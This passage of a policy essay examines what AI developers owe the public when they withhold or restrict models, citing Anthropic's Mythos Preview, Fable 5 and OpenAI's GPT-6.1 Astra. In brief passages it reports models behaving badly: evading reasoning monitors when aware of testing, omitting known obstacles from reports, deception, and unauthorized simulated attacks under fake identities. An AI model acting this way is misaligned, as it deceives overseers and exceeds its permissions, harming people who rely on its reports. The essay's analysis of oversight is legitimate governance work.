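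Many people complained within hours. Dean Ball, writing before the government shut off the same model, said the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that people developing AI for cancer research would get worse help. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research, so he thought the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew.

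The day after the release, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible. Willison reported that flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, though he would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, called the secrecy a serious mistake. But he thought Anthropic had legitimate competitive and safety reasons to stop others from building frontier models with Fable 5.

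Mowshowitz is right that a business doesn't normally have to help its rivals. Making the limit visible removed the worst of the harm, because researchers could look for a substitute. But that didn't resolve Howard's objection, since Anthropic's staff could still use the model for work that the company denied to everyone else. Patel's proposal wouldn't resolve it either, because it allows the same refusal.

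The quick reversal is encouraging, but it depended on Anthropic having disclosed the limit, and critics can't get restrictions reversed if they never hear about them.

### Did Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview to save computing power?

Some observers, including Gizmodo, suspected that Anthropic rationed its best models partly because it couldn't serve everyone. This is plausible. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic later charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5. The listed price of Mythos Preview was two and a half times that, which suggests the earlier model was expensive to run.

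But a shortage doesn't explain the form of the restriction well. A company short of computing power can raise its price or start a waiting list, and has no obvious reason to care what its customers do with the model. Anthropic limited its partners to cybersecurity work and gave them free credits, which used scarce computing power without bringing in revenue. It also linked the wider release to safety, saying in late May that it had made "swift progress" on safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).

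Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* found Anthropic's case credible, and later tests of similar models confirmed that the hacking skills were real. Limited computing power may well have affected how many organizations got access in April, but it poorly explains which ones Anthropic chose and what it let them do.

### Alexander on the charge of a corporate plot

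A broader accusation is that AI companies exaggerate the dangers to advertise their products, to distract people from more ordinary harms, or to persuade governments to shut out smaller rivals. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says all three claims are clearly false.

He first argues that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10 percent or more. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it.

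He then argues that the companies' leaders had these worries before they started their companies. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he described his fear of an arms race between developers and his hope that they could cooperate. He is unlikely to have invented the danger to protect a business he wouldn't start for several more years.

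Alexander shows fairly convincingly that the fear is sincere, but sincere people can still favor themselves when deciding how to respond to a danger. Amodei could have believed everything he said in 2013, and Anthropic could still have drawn Fable 5's limits to suit its own position. A worried company is also likely to think it is the safest one to lead, and if it does, it may not notice any conflict between its interests and the public's.

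People often judge a company's sincerity by what it gives up. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had several times sacrificed revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. A company that withholds a model from customers sacrifices revenue, but it gives up much less if it keeps using the model internally. If the researcher who valued $100,000 of computing at $1 million of research is even half right, the company may gain more by using the model than it would have earned by selling access, which would make withholding much weaker evidence of good faith.

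### How motive and internal use affect legitimacy

Courts make a judge who owns shares in a company step aside from its cases, even if she would rule correctly, because the losing side can't tell whether the shares influenced her. An AI developer's commercial motives similarly give the public a good reason not to let it be the only judge of how dangerous its model is. Those motives don't make a restriction wrong. If Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview both for safety and because it had too few computers, a hospital that the model might have endangered is just as safe.

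In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion, even after Anthropic had shared unpublished material. This criticism of the reasoning does not imply that the risk was high. Still, a company that reasons poorly about the safety of its own research, where it has the most to gain, can't expect people to accept its judgment on trust.

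Internal use raises a different problem, which would remain even if the company had perfect motives. A developer that uses a dangerous model may expose outsiders to harm without their consent, so it needs some of the same authority as a developer that releases one. How much it needs depends on the work. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic has a stake in whether its staff use Model 2 to tidy up a billing page. But if they let it help train a more powerful successor, a mistake could harm people outside the company, and those people have the same claim to some control over that risk as they would over the risk from a release.

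The company can avoid most of this problem by not using the model either. OpenAI's training pause in September came close to that. The company loses research as well as sales during such a pause, so pausing is also better evidence that it believes its own warnings.

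## What a developer that withholds owes the public

The day after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for the decision but found it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. Jackson wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. That would answer much of the objection to releases, but it would do little for people who go without a model, because such a regulator rules only on models that a company wants to sell and can't make a company release one it has withheld.

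Few people want officials to force a company to release a model it thinks is dangerous, so people denied access need another way to hold the company to account. It might help if the company published its reasons, notified the people affected, let outsiders check its evidence, disclosed its criteria for granting selected access, offered a way to appeal, and set a date to review the decision.

### Reasons and notice

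People who can't use a model usually can't tell whether the company is withholding it to protect someone or because doing so is convenient. Publishing the reasons addresses this and lets outsiders hold the company to them later. For example, when Anthropic wrote that it didn't yet have robust enough safeguards for a model like Mythos Preview, its customers could reasonably expect a public version once it did.

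Writing down reasons takes little effort, though publishing them may embarrass the company or reveal some of its research to rivals. A harder problem is that full reasons can reveal the danger. A company that explained which step in making a virus its model had mastered would show attackers what to ask for. California's AI safety law, SB 53, addresses a similar problem by letting developers black out passages in the documents they must publish, for reasons such as protecting public safety or trade secrets. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A company that withholds a model could likewise name the type of danger in public and show the evidence to a few officials.

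Reasons can also be too vague to be useful. A customer learns very little from OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" unless she knows what the bar was.

Giving notice addresses a different complaint, that of people who had made plans. A business that learns in August that an October release will be delayed can renew its contract with another supplier. When a developer decides to release a model, the people who most need notice are those attackers might target, because they need time to repair their software. OpenAI served both groups when it launched GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model first to organizations in its Daybreak Access program and told paying customers to expect it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

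Advance notice of a withdrawal also reaches criminals, who can rush to use a model's hacking skills before they are removed. A company may therefore have to restrict a dangerous model first and explain afterward. Users get no notice at all when a restriction is hidden, as Fable 5's limits were. Notice also can't reach a patient whose treatment will come late because a company withheld a model she has never heard of.

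### Outside checking

A company that publishes its reasons still judges its own evidence. Jackson points out that OpenAI seemingly waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data, which is a good reason to want more than the company's word. But outside checks require money, time and scarce experts, and each additional person with access to a dangerous model might leak it.

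An examiner of a planned release mainly looks for dangers that the company has missed or played down. An examiner of a withheld model also has to check whether the company has exaggerated the dangers, and must be free to report that the model is safer than the company says. She should ask, too, whether the company still uses the model.

An outside examiner's tests may mislead her. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well mainly when it suspects a test, the examiner could wrongly conclude that its developer was being too cautious. She would also need to see records of the model's ordinary work.

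### Criteria, appeals and review dates

When a developer gives access only to selected partners, those left out suspect favoritism. Publishing the criteria lets them see what they would have to show, but impostors can see it too. A bank handles this by publishing which documents a new customer must bring and keeping secret how it spots forgeries, and an AI developer could do the same. Criteria fail if they are so broad that any choice would fit them, or if the company writes them after picking its partners.

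An appeal helps someone whom the company has misjudged, such as the biologist in Lahore whose laboratory is as secure as one in Boston. It is the only one of the six that can directly change the result. But appeals take a lot of work to hear. If 300,000 organizations wanted a model and only 1 percent appealed, the company would have 3,000 cases. An appeal is also worth little if the employee who rejected the application hears it.

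A review date helps prevent a temporary restriction from lasting through neglect. Setting one is easy, but a company can renew the restriction every three months without reconsidering it. Legislators often solve this problem with a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless they vote to keep it. Automatic expiry would be reckless for a model that can attack hospitals, so if the company misses a review, the evidence should go to an outside examiner instead.

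Most of these procedures also suit a release, but the timing differs. Nobody can recall open weights, so outside checks and hearings have to come before the release, and a review date afterward is of little use. A company can withhold a model immediately and justify the decision soon afterward.

### Being heard and changing the result

A company could publish its reasons, hold a public consultation and then do what it had already planned. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that affected people need ways to challenge corporate AI decisions as well as comment on them. Following Pettit, among others, they think the possibility of a challenge keeps the powerful responsive. For this to work, they argue, people must be able to organize, the company must not control every stage of the decision, and outsiders need information that didn't come from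 the company.

Organizing is especially important when a developer cancels a model. A rejected applicant can appeal on the facts of her own case, but a cancellation treats everybody alike, so only a group such as a patients' association or a trade body is likely to have the time and expertise to contest it.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a more exact way to tell consultation from power. They describe six levels, modeled on those for self-driving cars, according to how much of a decision has passed from the company to a democratic process, such as a panel of citizens chosen by lot. Their levels could apply to a withheld model like this:

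| Level | What the public process can do | Example for a withheld model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company cancels the model by itself |
| 1 | Advise | A panel recommends wider access, and the company may ignore it |
| 2 | Write a decision that stands unless the company vetoes it under preset rules | A panel writes the access criteria, and the company may change them only on stated security grounds |
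| 3 | Bind the company | The panel's criteria apply, and the company has no veto |
| 4 | Start automatically | A binding review opens once a finished model has been withheld for 90 days |
| 5 | Decide when and how such reviews happen | Public bodies can change the 90 days |

A company that only publishes its reasons and gives notice stays at level 0, however thorough it is. Allowing appeals to an independent body whose rulings are final is closer to level 3, though only for individual cases. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a company might put its release decisions at level 2 and the rules for its model's behavior at level 4. A binding decision can also include its own review date, by expiring after a set time or when a model passes a particular test.

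Companies' experiments have mostly been at level 1. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. It used the results to train a research model, and later used one of the clauses in training a model that it deployed. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of gathering public views. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, objects that this work was purely advisory and had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releases. Cohen and Suzor note that a company that runs its own consultation also chooses the questions, and can leave out those that might cost it money.

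Giving the public more power isn't always an improvement. The Odyssean Institute concludes that the participants in Anthropic's exercise had too little background, and quotes some of the rules they produced, including "AI should be more convenient". Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a poor process binding power may bind everyone to a bad decision. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the institute cites, thinks mass participation in AI takes a lot of resources and would rather make ordinary administration more democratic.

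Himmelreich's advice is probably better for access decisions. A hospital that Glasswing turned down needs a competent appeals officer by next week, and a citizens' assembly would take months. An assembly is better suited to questions such as how large a risk of disaster is worth a year of faster medical research, because the answer depends partly on a value judgment, over which experts have no special authority.

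### What the law requires

Current law mostly concerns releases. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new model, a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators had. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, with an exception for testing and development. Giving selected outsiders access therefore generally counts as deployment, but using a model only within the company does not.

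The law requires a developer's framework to cover internal use. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law, and they cover the danger of using a model, not the reasons for not selling it.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California generally gives them 15 days. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late for either GPT-6.1 Astra or the first Glasswing partners.

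The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and report serious incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, suggests that the rules also do not cover purely internal use unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. It would be hard to say whether the rules cover a model used internally to write training data for its successor.

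None of the three laws requires a developer to justify withholding a model. If anything, legislators are making withholding easier. In August 2026 the EU gained powers to inspect models due for release and restrict their access to the market, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The report also describes an American bill, which Lieu supports, that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. A company could also use that ability on customers who had done nothing wrong, and the report mentions no right for them to object.

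### GPT-6.1 Astra and Glasswing compared

Companies can adopt all six procedures without a law. On the public record, OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra met few of them, and Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners met more:

| Procedure | GPT-6.1 Astra | Glasswing partners |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Brief, and only after a newspaper report | Detailed for the restriction, less so for the choice of partners |
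| Notice | None before the newspaper report | Given when Anthropic announced the model |
| Outside checking | None made public | Of the model's skills, but not of the choice |
| Open criteria | Not relevant, since no customers got access | Partly |
| Appeal | None made public | None made public |
| Review date | None made public | Reviewed in practice |

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The company had done better in August, when it told Axios on its own initiative that it was slowing GPT-6 Astra and tied the delay to a danger level in its published framework. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained GPT-6.1's deception and overstepping in interviews and statements.

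Outsiders learned far more about the model OpenAI was selling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 70 pages long and has sections on internal deployment and evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. It also compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model set off about half as many serious warnings.

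No such comparison is public for GPT-6.1 Astra. On the day OpenAI confirmed the model's cancellation, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations, some of them using fake identities. Without scores for both models, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse than the model customers already had.

OpenAI has less right than an ordinary manufacturer to say that a canceled product is nobody else's business because, as Jackson reports, it planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Mowshowitz reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. If it shares GPT-6.1's base, its users have a good reason to ask what went wrong with GPT-6.1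 and how OpenAI fixed it.

People who wanted GPT-6.1 Astra have a much weaker complaint. They could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and the day after the news they could also buy a model that nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. Neither was as good as the model they had hoped for, but nobody was left without an alternative. Gangwar couldn't say whether GPT-6.1 Astra might still be released, and most customers had little reason to care after OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

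Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview while keeping the model from the public, which was unusual. AISI and the partners could confirm that the hacking skills were real. This evidence supports the restriction, but it is little help in deciding who should have been exempt from it.

Anthropic disclosed only part of its criteria for choosing partners. When it expanded the program in June, it estimated how many people a major attack on most of its partners could affect, but that figure describes organizations it had already chosen. It gives applicants no threshold to meet and doesn't show how Anthropic ranked the many organizations that would qualify. A regional hospital that wasn't chosen can't tell from the figure how close it came.

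Anthropic's announcements also don't describe any way for that hospital to appeal. The company did revisit the restriction, expanding the program after eight weeks and releasing Fable 5 a week later. The hospital was lucky that the wait was short, because it had no way to shorten it. Programs like Glasswing may matter more in the future because, as Futurum Group notes, the best model businesses can buy off the shelf is now deliberately a step behind what developers know their models can do.

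### Would these duties punish caution?

A defender of withholding will say that these duties give developers a reason to release doubtful models or hide them. OpenAI had just given up a launch on the eve of its developer conference, and Jackson describes users promising to switch to Anthropic. If the company also had to publish a long report, admit inspectors and hear appeals, it might judge the next doubtful model good enough to sell, or cancel it and tell nobody. Anthropic's critics got most of their material from what it disclosed about Mythos Preview, and a company that never mentioned such a model would have drawn less criticism that spring.

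This objection to treating withholding and release alike is serious, but less so if the developer's duties grow with the length of the restriction, the number of people it affects and the difficulty of finding a substitute. Cohen and Suzor similarly think that the right amount of public challenge depends on the system and its use. The three factors combine more like a product than a sum, because withholding a model from everyone for a year does little harm if an equally good one is on sale.

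By that measure, OpenAI owed its customers a one-page explanation of why it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, and perhaps the test scores. It owed more to people the model might harm if staff kept using it, but those duties come from the risk of internal use and would apply even if no customer had wanted the model. Anthropic owed more in April 2026, when a hospital had no public substitute for Mythos Preview. It would have been reasonable then for Anthropic to publish its criteria and offer a quick appeal, but both would have mattered much less once Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were widely available for defensive work.

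The timing also keeps it easy for a company to be cautious. It could cancel a model immediately and have a month to publish its reasons, but it would have to finish the outside checks before releasing a dangerous model. None of the six procedures has to end in a forced release. A successful appeal would at most add a vetted user to an existing program.

Scaled duties don't solve the problem of secret cancellations, because nobody can ask for reasons about a model they don't know exists. A small change to California's law would help. Large developers already have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law could also require them to list each finished model they have used for more than three months without releasing it, and to give the reason. The state could keep the details confidential and publish the number of models.
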